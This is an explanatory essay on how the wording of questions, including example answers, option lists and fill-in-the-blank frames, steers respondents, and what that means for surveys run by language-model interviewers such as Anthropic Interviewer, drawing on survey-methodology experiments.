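# How question design steers the answers that language-model interviewers get: examples, number ranges, option lists and fill-in-the-blank formats

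## How a question shapes an answer, and how a language model asks one

Question design is the choice of a question's words, examples, answer options and format. Survey researchers have worked on it for decades, because people often give different answers when the wording changes even slightly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now also interview people about their values, preferences and opinions, sometimes tens of thousands of people in a week, and they write many of their questions during the conversation. A language-model interviewer questions a person, called the respondent, and uses the replies to choose or write the next question. Elicitation means drawing out what someone values, prefers or believes by asking them questions.

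Suppose an employer wants to know how its staff would like to split the working week between home and the office. An interviewer could ask in at least five ways:

1. As a plain open question: "How would you like to split your working week between home and the office?"
2. With example answers: "How would you like to split your working week? For example, Mondays and Fridays at home?"
3. With options: "Would you rather work entirely at home, entirely at the office, or half and half?"
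4. With a number range: "How many days a week would you like to work from home, say two or three?"
5. As a sentence frame, an unfinished sentence for the respondent to complete: "I work best at ____, so I would like to spend ____ days a week there."

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words or with their own number, while a closed question has them pick one of the answers supplied.

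A respondent who would like to work four days at home and Wednesdays at the office can say exactly that in reply to the plain open question. The list of options doesn't include four days at home, so she has to round to "entirely at home" or "half and half". If the question mentions "two or three" days, she may worry that four is too much to ask for and say three. The fill-in-the-blank sentence only makes sense if she works best in one particular place, which she may not believe. Survey researchers call such a built-in assumption a presupposition.

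### The four stages of answering

The standard account of how people answer questions goes back to a 1984 chapter by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. In this account, respondents understand the question (comprehension), recall relevant information (retrieval), form a judgement if the question calls for one, and give an answer (response).

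Tourangeau's example is a question asking whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. At comprehension, some people count back fourteen days while others think of this calendar week plus the one before. At retrieval, two similar visits may have merged into one memory. At judgment, people who remember a visit but can't date it have to decide whether it falls inside the period. At the response stage, some may leave out an embarrassing visit or wonder whether a phone call to the doctor's office counts.

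A doctor's visit at least happened or didn't. Preferences and opinions are looser, and Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, worked out what the four stages look like for them. They treat an attitude as a network of beliefs, memories and feelings in long-term memory. Nobody retrieves the whole network in the middle of a survey. Retrieval works like drawing a sample, and the sample contains too many of the beliefs that happen to come to mind easily. The respondent then places each belief on a scale, gives it a weight and combines the lot, perhaps by averaging:

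judgement = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each b is how strongly a retrieved belief counts for or against the thing being judged, and each w is its weight. Say someone has three equally weighted thoughts about working from home: it is quiet (+3), it saves the commute (+2) and it is lonely (−4). If all three come to mind, the average is about 0.3, close to indifference. If the loneliness doesn't come to mind, the average is 2.5, even though the person's beliefs are the same. Finally, the respondent has to fit the judgement to the answers on offer, and may edit it to match earlier answers or sound respectable.

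The five wordings affect this process at different stages. The plain open question relies most on retrieval, since respondents have to formulate an answer from what comes to mind instead of selecting one. It too steers answers, towards whatever is easy to recall. Example answers can affect comprehension, because "Mondays and Fridays" suggests that the employer is interested in particular days and not in a total, and retrieval, because those two days are now easy to think of. Options most clearly affect the response stage, where the respondent has to fit "four days" to one of the options, though a respondent may also read the list as a clue to what the question is about. A number range can affect judgement by setting a standard against which four days looks like a lot. A number that pulls numerical answers towards itself is called an anchor. A sentence frame affects comprehension through what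 it presupposes, and also affects the response, since the answer has to fit the gap.

It takes an experiment to find out which of these possible routes an effect takes. Tourangeau and Rasinski ran one with a questionnaire item about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. When a block of questions on inflation came immediately before the item, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 8.8% when the same questions were scattered through the questionnaire and 12.5% when neutral questions came before the item. Apparently people who had never heard of the bill took it for an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the researchers added wording that made clear what the issue was, and the effect went away. The effect therefore arose in comprehension, since a clearer description should not have removed it if the inflation questions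 had worked by stirring up worries about prices.

Tourangeau treated the four stages as an idealisation from the start, since a respondent may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. The stages also leave out motivation and manners. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, developed the theory at book length, but Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts two supplements to it. One is satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to be done with the question. The other treats an interview as a conversation, in which people try to work out what the other party wants. Both matter when the interviewer is a machine that replies instantly and asks one question after another.

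### Steering, and the experiment that measures it

Steering is a change in answers caused by how someone asks a question. Many respondents have no settled opinion before they are asked. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that those who know and care little about an issue may form an attitude on the spot from superficial cues. Such a person may have no true answer to use as a baseline, so a workable definition compares the answers people give to different wordings of the question.

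If Y(w) is the answer a person would give to wording w, and Y(v) is the same person's answer to wording v, then the steering effect of w relative to v is the average of Y(w) − Y(v) over the population. Researchers can't observe both answers cleanly in the same person, because hearing the first wording can affect the answer to the second. In a split-ballot experiment, they instead assign respondents to the two wordings at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, mood and other characteristics. They then estimate the effect by subtracting the average answer to v from the average answer to w.

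*‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes an example from Pew's January 2019 survey. Half the respondents rated the availability of "jobs" in their area, and the other half rated the availability of "good jobs". In the first group, 60% said there were plenty, compared with 48% in the second. Pew assigned the wordings at random, so the 12-point gap comes from the word "good".

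That difference may not be steering, since good jobs really are scarcer than jobs. Pew also described an imaginary election to respondents and varied how many people out of a million voted illegally. When the number was one, 41% of respondents considered it a major problem, and when it was ten thousand, 69% did. That is a sensible reaction to different facts. A split-ballot difference counts as steering only when both wordings are supposed to ask for the same thing, as the five questions about the working week are. Researchers have to decide whether that is so, because it can't be determined statistically.

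A comparison of two wordings can also find no difference even when wording affects answers. Both wordings may push answers equally hard in the same direction, or one may push half the respondents up and the other half down. The sample may also be too small to detect the effect. With 500 people per group and answers near 50%, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Reducing that to 3 points takes roughly 2,100 people per group.

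### How a language-model interviewer works

In its simplest form the interviewer is a loop around a single model. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, built an open-source version on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researcher first writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the respondent doesn't see. At every turn the software sends the model this prompt together with the entire conversation so far, and the model's output is the next question:

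qₜ₊₁ = M(P, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ, aₜ)

P is the system prompt, the q's and a's are the questions and answers so far, and M is the model. Each new question and its answer are added to the history, and the process repeats. So only the instructions, the conversation and the habits the model learned in training can shape a question.

Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt assigns the model the role of a professor of qualitative methods. It then sets out an interview guide, which lists the topics and main questions to cover, with a fixed opening question so that every interview starts the same way and a limit of around 30 questions. General rules follow the guide. Most of the conversation consists of probes, follow-up questions that ask for more about an answer just given, and the prompt includes a few sample probes, such as "Can you offer an example?" To prevent steering, it also tells the interviewer to "never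 suggest possible answers to a question, not even a broad theme." The prompt ends with short codes for the model to output when the respondent wants to stop or writes something alarming. When the software detects a code, it shows a prepared closing message instead.

Other designers give the model less freedom. In *AInterviewer*, Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) argue that weak control over question wording makes interviews hard to compare, and their platform can ask every respondent the main questions word for word. It splits the remaining work between separate language-model components. One decides whether the respondent has already answered a coming question, another rephrases that question to fit the conversation, and a third writes probes. The rephrasing can still narrow a question. In one of their illustrations, a question about using AI at work becomes a request to say more about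 the writing tasks the respondent mentioned earlier, which leaves out her other uses of AI.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of this kind with two trained but non-expert human interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned university students to the system or a human interviewer, used the same chat interface and interview guide for both, and analysed 41 interviews. The language model asked more than twice as many questions per interview. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also had to discard the first day's four model-led interviews because the system repeated questions and, in one case, produced long passages unrelated to the interview.

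Voice interviews use the same loop, with a speech recogniser at the start and a speech synthesiser at the end, as *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes. Older automated phone surveys play fixed recordings and take answers from the keypad. A voice interviewer can improvise, but live transcription gets about one word in ten wrong on average. Misheard words go into the conversation history, where the next question may build on them.

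### Anthropic Interviewer

The largest published example is Anthropic Interviewer, a tool from the company that develops Claude. Anthropic (2025) introduced it in December 2025 with a test on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. The tool works in three stages.

In planning, Claude receives a system prompt with the research goal, guidance on good interview practice and the team's hypotheses about each group. It drafts questions and a conversation flow, and human researchers edit and approve the plan. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting as it goes. Afterward, a researcher analyzes the transcripts with the tool, which takes the plan as input and produces answers to the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool groups the transcripts by theme and counts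 how many people raised each one.

Respondents liked the conversation, and about 97% rated it at least 5 out of 7 for how well it captured their thoughts. These ratings are very weak evidence of whether the questions steered their answers, because each respondent saw only one wording and had nothing to compare it with.

On the day it announced the tool, Anthropic opened it to Claude users for a week. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions, first about hopes and then about concerns, and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude-based classifiers then assigned each person a single main wish. Many people began by talking about productivity but moved on to something else, such as more time with family, when the interviewer asked what larger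 hope lay behind it. Anthropic takes this as revealing a deeper priority. That may be right, but asking about a larger hope presupposes that there is one, so a person who only wants her emails answered has to come up with something. A split ballot with and without that question could distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

### Asking in order to predict

Some language-model interviewers have a narrower purpose. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in which a model questions a person freely so that a model can afterwards predict that person's choices. If f stands for the choices the person would really make, s for the transcript and f̂(s) for the predictions based on it, the aim is to ask questions that keep this quantity small on average:

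α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the time and effort the person spends, A is the disagreement between predicted and real choices, and α and β set how much each counts.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask three types of question, basing each new question on the earlier answers. In generative active learning, the model invents a specific case for the person to judge, such as an article she might want to read. Yes/no questions are more general, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" Open-ended questions might be about the person's hobbies and why she enjoys them. The experiments involved 388 people and covered three topics: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which e-mail addresses a website should accept. After up to five minutes of questions, the person judged a set of new cases, and the model separately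 predicted her answers. Its predictions were generally better than when it had asked no questions.

Comparing answers with later choices can show which answers are closer to what people would actually choose, whereas a split ballot can show only that two wordings produce different answers. In the e-mail task, one participant, working without an interviewer, wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Presumably .com was what came to mind. The comparison would fail if the questioning also changed the later choices, because a model could then score well by making people more predictable. Li and colleagues checked for such a shift and saw none.

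### What a printed questionnaire does not do

Everyone who fills in a printed questionnaire reads the same words, but in the Anthropic study the interviewer introduced even scripted questions differently. Two participants posted their transcripts online, as *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. Both were asked what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand. The interviewer introduced the question as "bigger picture" to one and "more aspirational" to the other, and the second phrase could plausibly invite a grander wish. Anthropic also told participants in the December interviews that Claude might draw on their earlier conversations if they had switched on its memory feature, so two people who gave identical answers could still get different questions.

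This complicates the split ballot, because a researcher can't randomly assign a wording that doesn't exist until the respondent has spoken. She can randomly assign the interviewer's instructions instead. For instance, half the respondents could get an interviewer whose prompt forbids example answers, and half an interviewer without that rule. The platform by Gårdhus and colleagues can allocate respondents to different versions of an interview in this way.

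No one reads the generated questions before respondents see them. Anthropic's researchers approved the plan, but the model sent its follow-ups directly to respondents. Even at five follow-ups per interview, 80,508 interviews would contain about 400,000 of these unreviewed questions.

The last difference is statistical. Every interviewer has habits, and human interviewers have different ones. If each interviewer shifts the answers by some amount of her own, the variance of a survey's average is roughly

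σ²/n + τ²/k

where σ² is the variance between respondents, n the number of respondents, τ² the variance between interviewers' shifts and k the number of interviewers. Hiring more interviewers shrinks the second term. A study that uses one model with one prompt has k = 1, however many people it reaches. With 80,508 respondents the ordinary margin of error on a percentage is about a third of a point, so if a habit of the model moves answers by five points, the result will be very precise and five points off.

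Such habits are easy to find. Both posted transcripts contain a summary of the respondent's views followed by "Does that sound right?" Geiecke and Jaravel instructed their model to ask one question per message and found that current models have trouble following this instruction. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports the same problem elsewhere. Of 230 turns in which a bot asked something, 66 contained two or more questions.

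When one model conducts every interview, a researcher who spots a bad habit can correct it in all later interviews by changing one instruction, which nobody has managed with a team of human interviewers. The transcripts of a text interview also preserve every question exactly as the respondent saw it. But the model has to stay the same throughout the study. Guven and colleagues ran theirs on their own machines partly because companies update hosted models without announcement. An update halfway through a study would give the remaining respondents a different interviewer.

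## Example answers placed inside a question

An example answer is a possible reply that an interviewer includes in an open question, usually after "such as" or "for example". Respondents can still answer however they like, but the example may change their answers in at least four ways.

In the question about the working week, the example "Mondays and Fridays at home" shows respondents what kind of thing counts as an answer and brings those days and similar ones to mind. It can also make dissimilar answers harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. A person who would have suggested mornings at home and afternoons in the office may never think of it. Some respondents will also take the example as a hint that the employer is probably willing to agree to Mondays and Fridays.

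An example in a question widens the range of answers if it reminds people of something they would have left out, and narrows it if it keeps them from thinking of other answers. The effect depends a lot on what people would have thought of without the example.

### Examples as reminders

Much of the evidence comes from questions about food, since people eat many things and forget many of them. In *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014) asked people how much they ate from categories such as dairy, poultry, vegetables and grain, and varied the examples in the questions. People who saw examples reported more servings than people who saw none. Examples of frequently eaten foods led to higher reports than examples of rarely eaten foods, and atypical examples affected the answers more than typical ones.

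Frequency, or how often people eat a food, is easy to confuse with typicality, or how good an example of its category the food seems. Milk is a frequent and typical dairy food. People often eat the cheese on pizza too, but few think of pizza when they hear "dairy". Naming milk in a question about dairy therefore adds little, because hardly anyone forgets it, while naming pizza reminds people of something they ate but would not have counted.

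Naming an item as an example can add far more mentions when few respondents would have mentioned it unprompted. Suppose a share p of respondents would mention an item without help, and naming it in the question prompts a share r of the others to mention it too. The example then raises the share who mention the item by r(1 − p). If r is one half, an item that 90% would have mentioned anyway gains 5 percentage points, and an item that 10% would have mentioned gains 45.

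In another experiment, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues compared open questions with closed ones. Respondents tended to leave foods out of their open answers, but less so when the question had named those foods as examples. This suggests that the examples improved recall, but doesn't prove it, because the comparison treats the closed answers as more complete, and a list can also lead people to tick foods they didn't eat.

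Redline (2011), in *Clarifying Survey Questions*, a dissertation that Tourangeau supervised, also found that respondents reported higher consumption when the examples were foods people eat often than when they were foods people rarely eat. Where and how she presented a short list of examples made no apparent difference. But in her web and automated phone surveys, respondents were least likely to follow instructions about what to include if the instructions came after the question. An interviewer that ends a message with "for example, family" probably can't assume respondents will overlook it.

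### Examples that crowd out other answers

The clearest evidence that examples crowd out other answers comes from memory experiments. In *Self-paced part-list cuing* (Wallner and Bäuml, 2021), 144 students studied 24 unrelated nouns, did arithmetic for two minutes, and then tried to recall 12 of the nouns from their initial letters. One group first saw the other 12 nouns, presented as an aid, and recalled 37.3% of the target words. A group that didn't see them recalled 49.5%, so seeing the other nouns reduced recall by about a quarter.

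A third group could press a button to see the 12 nouns whenever they liked. Nearly all of them did, after about 50 seconds on average, and they recalled 46.9%, which is not significantly different from recall without help. By then they had already retrieved most of what they would recall: when Wallner and Bäuml timed a separate group without cues, it had recalled 43% after one minute and 49% after two. The harm seems to come from seeing the cues early, and an example inside a question always comes early, before the respondent has said anything.

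Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations for why showing people some words from a list can make the others harder to recall. Under blocking, the cue words become so strong in memory that they keep coming to mind instead of the others. Under inhibition, retrieving the cue words suppresses the rest. Under strategy disruption, the cues disrupt the order in which people would otherwise have recalled the list. No single explanation accounts for every finding, and Lehmer and Bäuml think different mechanisms operate depending on how people learned the material. They also describe experiments in which cue words helped people recall the remaining items. This happened when people could no longer easily bring to mind the circumstances in which they had learned the list, for instance after 48 hours.

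It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an interview about values. Describing one's values differs from recalling a list of nouns learned five minutes ago, and few questions contain twelve examples. Psychologists have found part-list cueing in general knowledge as well as in freshly learned lists, so the effect could plausibly occur, but the one-quarter loss is not a reliable estimate of its size. Someone who last thought about what she wants from life several years ago may even be closer to the 48-hour case, where cues help.

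*Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* reports a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers predicted that examples would increase recall when they pointed to kinds of events that people find hard to remember, and might reduce it when they pointed to kinds that come to mind easily. The results generally fitted these predictions, which agrees with the food experiments. Obvious examples remind hardly anyone of anything, but they can still interfere with recall.

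### The same number of answers, but different ones

An example can also change which answers people give without changing how many they give. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions*, by Tourangeau, Sun and colleagues (2016), discusses this as the focusing hypothesis, the idea that examples make respondents more likely to report the examples they were given.

In *I Say, They Say*, Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2021) tested how examples affect answers to a question about multitasking in a US telephone survey of 1,761 people. They randomly assigned respondents to hear "watching TV or watching kids" as examples, "walking or talking with someone else", or no examples. All the groups named about the same number of activities on average, but people who heard examples were more likely to report those activities, and people who heard none more often named something else. Counting the activities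 alone would have missed this effect.

Examples can shift opinions even when everyone would have thought of them anyway. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022) asked half of a web panel of 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media, and the other half how much they had in "social media like Facebook and Twitter". With the examples, 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7% without them, and 14.3% had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence, compared with 21.0%.

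Respondents then said which of 15 platforms they had considered. Both groups averaged between four and five, and nearly eight in ten respondents had considered Facebook whether or not the question named it. So the examples did not remind people of Facebook, but they may have given Facebook and Twitter more weight in Tourangeau and Rasinski's weighted average.

The paper reports no support for the focusing hypothesis, which is a fair reading because the named platforms gained nothing. There is a faint sign of crowding out, as Snapchat fell from 37.3% to 30.5% in the group with examples and "other" platforms fell from 26.0% to 19.3%. But with 15 comparisons, we would expect about one false positive, so this is weak evidence.

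The shift in confidence came mostly from Slovenia, where the fewest people used social media, and from respondents without higher education. Graduates answered much the same either way. The paper suggests that some respondents process questions superficially and rely on the examples. Whatever the reason, researchers comparing graduates with non-graduates, or one country with another, could mistake a difference in sensitivity to the examples for a difference in opinion.

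### The case for examples

Leaving examples out also causes problems, because respondents often misjudge what a question covers. Fricker and Dashen, in *How Do People Interpret Open-Ended Categorical Questions*, found that people systematically misread category names. They were most likely to include wrong items when they took a category to mean things that serve some goal. For example, someone asked about sports equipment might include the car she drives to matches.

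The 1990 US census form gave examples in its question on Hispanic origin, and the 2000 form dropped them. *The Effects of Questionnaire Design on Reporting of Detailed Hispanic Groups* (Martin, 2002) reports an experiment in which the Census Bureau mailed a 1990-style form to some randomly chosen households during the 2000 census. Households that received the new form wrote in a specific group, such as Colombian, less often and wrote "Hispanic", "Latino" or "Spanish" more often. Those answers were true but less detailed than the bureau wanted. The forms differed in other ways, so the examples probably account for only part of the gap.

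Values questions are more abstract than either of these. Some people asked "What are your core values?" can't tell whether to name a moral principle, a person or a way of spending Sunday, and may give up or repeat something respectable. A short example shows them what kind of answer is wanted. A strict ban would rule out such examples. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes a language-model interviewing system, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, and by that standard adding "such as Colombian" would make a question leading.

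But examples meant to clarify a question can also narrow people's answers. When ICF (2017), a consulting company, tried out a food-poisoning survey in test interviews, respondents "keyed in too closely on the examples" and sometimes left out foods they should have reported. Unlike a census form, an interviewer in a live conversation can ask the question without examples and give one only to people who turn out to need it.

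### Why language models add examples

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of example answers in a language model's questions. Guven and colleagues, for instance, varied the interviewer but not the examples. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt includes a rule against suggesting answers, a precaution they adopted from good interviewing practice. The experiments with printed, web and telephone questionnaires are still the best guide to the size of the effect.

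Models probably add examples to their questions unless told not to. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and a question with examples is quicker to answer and looks more considerate. This is often helpful in a chatbot's ordinary work, such as when it asks a user who wants help with a speech whether it should be funny or solemn. Examples seem to help more when the question is more abstract. An interviewer may also take examples from its instructions, which describe the research goals and sometimes the researchers' hypotheses. An example taken from a hypothesis would nudge respondents towards confirming it. All of this is plausible, but none of it has been tested directly.

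Instructions seem to help. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, told both GPT-4 and student interviewers not to give respondents "associations, suggestions, or ideas" for their answers. Both sometimes broke the rule, but the students committed 75% of the violations. That figure is rough because it comes from five interviews by the model and six by students, and it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have behaved without the rule. Tirumala and colleagues, who reviewed studies of voice interviewers, found no reports of a system making up answer choices. In one of those studies, the model administered a fixed survey of 123 questions, which leaves less room for improvisation.

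### How varied a model's examples are

The choice of examples matters as much as their presence, and language models tend towards common answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and measured how far each model agreed with the rest. It traced most of the agreement to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on sample conversations. Other work attributes it to preference optimisation, a later stage in which a model learns from people's choices between replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which, after this stage, 40–79% of the questions in one test got repeated answers that all meant the same thing.

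One cause is that human raters tend to prefer replies that a model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Training on their choices makes conventional replies even more common. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily help, since *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that larger models can produce less diverse output than smaller ones. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* also found models whose outputs were more varied than the human texts they were supposed to match.

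Asking a model for variety may not produce much of it. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families a creativity test in which they had to list words as different from one another as possible. About a quarter of their output came from their ten most frequent words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three families. Any single list presumably still looked varied.

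*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers from people and models to a survey question about how drone operators should handle respondents' data. The typical model answer touched on four themes and the typical human answer on one, yet the model answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 for people. Among people, 29.6% wanted their data deleted, while 11.1% of the model answers called for deletion. Examples written by a model for this question might well have looked broad but left out one of the most common human wishes.

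Nobody seems to have measured the examples that models put into interview questions, so applying these results to interviews is an inference. The one related measurement is in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), where a model wrote its ten main questions separately for each participant, but questions on the same theme were much alike across participants. If models repeat examples in the same way, thousands of respondents will hear the same few.

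Conventional examples would do little to inflate the items they name, since most people would have mentioned those anyway. But they don't remind anyone of unusual answers and may make people less likely to give them. With one model asking all the questions, that loss would go in the same direction in every interview.

### One values question, asked three ways

Suppose a woman has raised four children and treasures an hour alone each morning. An interviewer asks her, "What matters most to you in how you live?"

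With no example, she first has to work out whether the question is about principles, people or habits. She then thinks of the obvious things. In *The typicality effect in basic needs*, people listing basic needs named typical ones such as food and water more often and earlier than atypical ones such as religion and entertainment, and people may well recall values in a similar way. She thinks of family and health, judges both to be important, and says so. She might also think of the hour to herself if the interviewer gave her time.

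If the question includes "such as family", it seems at the comprehension stage to be about relationships. At retrieval, she thinks of her children, her sister and her late parents, and is less likely than before to think of the quiet mornings. If she does think of them, she compares them with family at the judgement stage, and an hour with a cup of tea looks trivial or even selfish. At the response stage, leaving family out would sound cold.

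If the question says "such as family, honesty or time alone", she can tell that people, principles and habits all count. The examples give her three places to start remembering, and no single one sets a standard that the hour alone might fall short of. She also has a harder time guessing what the interviewer hopes to hear. But she could simply pick one of the three and stop thinking.

To illustrate the possible effect on a survey with invented numbers, suppose that naming a value leads half of the people who would otherwise have left it out to mention it. Suppose also that the values the question doesn't name get a tenth fewer mentions when there is one example and a fifth fewer when there are three, which is less than the loss in Wallner and Bäuml's experiment.

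| Percentage who mention | No example | "Such as family" | "Such as family, honesty or time alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Health | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Work | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Honesty | 20 | 18 | 60 |
| Time alone | 10 | 9 | 55 |
| Faith | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Average number of values mentioned | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The single example barely changes how many values each person names, as in the multitasking experiment, but it tilts the answers towards family. The three dissimilar examples produce fuller answers and steer them much more. "Time alone" rises from joint last to third, ahead of health.

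Nearly half of the population may treasure time alone and have needed reminding, as people did about the pizza, or they may have been agreeable. A researcher could in principle check what people ate, but to check their values she would have to ask for details or see what they choose later.

The assumptions could also be wrong in a way that favours the three examples. If respondents take such a mixed list to mean that anything counts, few will copy from it, and they may more often mention values that aren't on it. A split-ballot experiment could test this by tracking health, work and faith, which none of the three wordings names. Respondents should mention these more often if the examples mainly clarify the question, and less often if the examples mainly keep them from thinking of other answers.

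## Lists of options and yes/no questions

Respondents are free to depart from an example answer, but a list sets the range of answers they are asked to choose from. It also reminds them of things they would not have thought to mention. Answers missing from the list become rare, even when the interviewer invites people to add their own. People tend to favour options near the top of a list when they read it and near the end when they hear it.

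### The same question with and without a list

In a phone survey of 1,500 voters just after the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked which one issue had mattered most to their choice (*High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama*, 2008). One version of the question listed five issues and allowed voters to name another, while the other version listed none. According to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), 58% chose the economy when they heard the list, but only 35% named it unprompted. The share giving an answer that wasn't one of the five issues was 8% with the list and 43% without it.

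If the two groups were alike, about a third of these voters chose one of the five listed issues but would have named a different one in their own words. Labels may explain part of this, since a voter worried about her mortgage might call that "the economy" once someone suggests it. The national exit poll offered the same five issues, and 63% of voters chose the economy. That result was close to the other survey that used the list and far from the open question, but agreement between surveys that share a list is poor evidence that the list isn't steering people.

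The wording of each option also affects the answers. In January 2002, Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 34% said foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 52% chose it, although it was only one part of foreign policy.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many comparisons between open questions and lists of options, and collected them in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. One question asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When the list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when there was no list. Presumably most people approve of independent thought but don't think of it when someone asks about raising children.

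Schuman and Presser also asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Their first list of job qualities produced very different answers from the open question. When they rebuilt the list from the open answers, the results of the two formats became more similar, though some differences remained. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the first list reflected the researchers' ideas about work and omitted some of the respondents' ideas.

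Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, conclude that researchers can often use a closed question of this kind only if its list is comprehensive. Leaving out an answer that many people would have given can change even the ranking of the listed items. Finding out what belongs on the list may take a large trial of the open question, and it may then be easier just to ask the open question. A language-model interviewer that writes a list mid-conversation hasn't run such a trial.

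### Why "other" rarely helps

Krosnick and Presser report that adding "or something else" to a list of options generally fails to combine the benefits of open and closed questions, because respondents tend to stick to the listed choices.

For a 1987 article in *Science*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One version of the question listed four problems that people rarely name (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and told respondents that they could name a different one. Only 2.4% of the people who got the open question named any of the four, but 60% of those who heard the list chose one of them, despite the invitation to name something else. Schuman and Scott picked unpopular options on purpose, so an ordinary list would distort answers less.

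Respondents likely choose listed options over "other" partly because doing so takes less effort. Krosnick and Presser describe a mild form of satisficing in which respondents give the first acceptable answer they consider. A list provides acceptable answers immediately, while "other" requires respondents to search their memory and find words. Someone who hears five national issues may also conclude that the question isn't about things like her local hospital.

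Software that classifies questions can miss this problem. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), which is about training a model to ask clarifying questions, includes instructions for deciding whether a question is open-ended. Under these instructions, a question counts as open-ended if it contains "such as" or "for example", or if it gives a list followed by "other". This correctly describes which answers a question permits, but not which answers people will give. It would have put Schuman and Scott's list and their open question in the same category.

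### What open questions miss

Open questions also restrict answers, though less visibly. Krosnick and Presser cite an experiment in which fewer people named crime and violence as the country's most important problem when the question was open than when crime was on a list of options. Respondents to the open question apparently left crime out because they thought of it as a local problem, a misunderstanding that the list corrected.

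The wording of an open question matters too. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, note that very few Americans mention global warming or the environment when asked the usual question about the most important problem facing the country today. People expressed more concern about both when asked a new version of the question, so a low figure on the usual one doesn't show that they are unconcerned.

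*What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answered open questions in American election surveys, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than inarticulate. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), found that open answers on balance reflect what concerns people. This supports using open questions to learn what is on someone's mind, though they don't give a complete inventory of what that person values.

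Schuman and Presser didn't conclude that either format was better. Their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions", they write in a passage of their book quoted by the design-book publisher Rosenfeld Media. But they thought that dropping open questions altogether would be a serious mistake, and they recommended comparing the two formats whenever a researcher starts work on a new question about values or problems. Schuman's (2012) *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* adds that two versions of a question are better than one because each reveals something different about public attitudes. On that view, 35% is closer to the share of voters who had the economy in mind, and 58% to the share who preferred it to four particular alternatives, so neither is the true share who cared most about it.

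### The order of the options

According to Pew Research Center, people usually favour the first options in questionnaires they fill in themselves (a primacy effect) and the last options in telephone surveys (a recency effect). Satisficing can explain both. A reader starts at the top and may stop at the first option that seems good enough, while a listener can't consider the options properly until the interviewer has finished, when the last ones are freshest in memory. If this carries over to interviews run by language models, a text interviewer would steer people toward the first options and a voice interviewer toward the last, even with identical wording.

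Pew deals with this by shuffling the options for each respondent, which spreads the effect across the options but doesn't remove it. Suppose a share s of respondents picks whatever comes first, and the rest choose as they otherwise would. If p is an option's share without any order effect and the list has m options, then the option gets

- (1 − s)p + s when it always comes first
- (1 − s)p when it never does
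- (1 − s)p + s/m when the order is random

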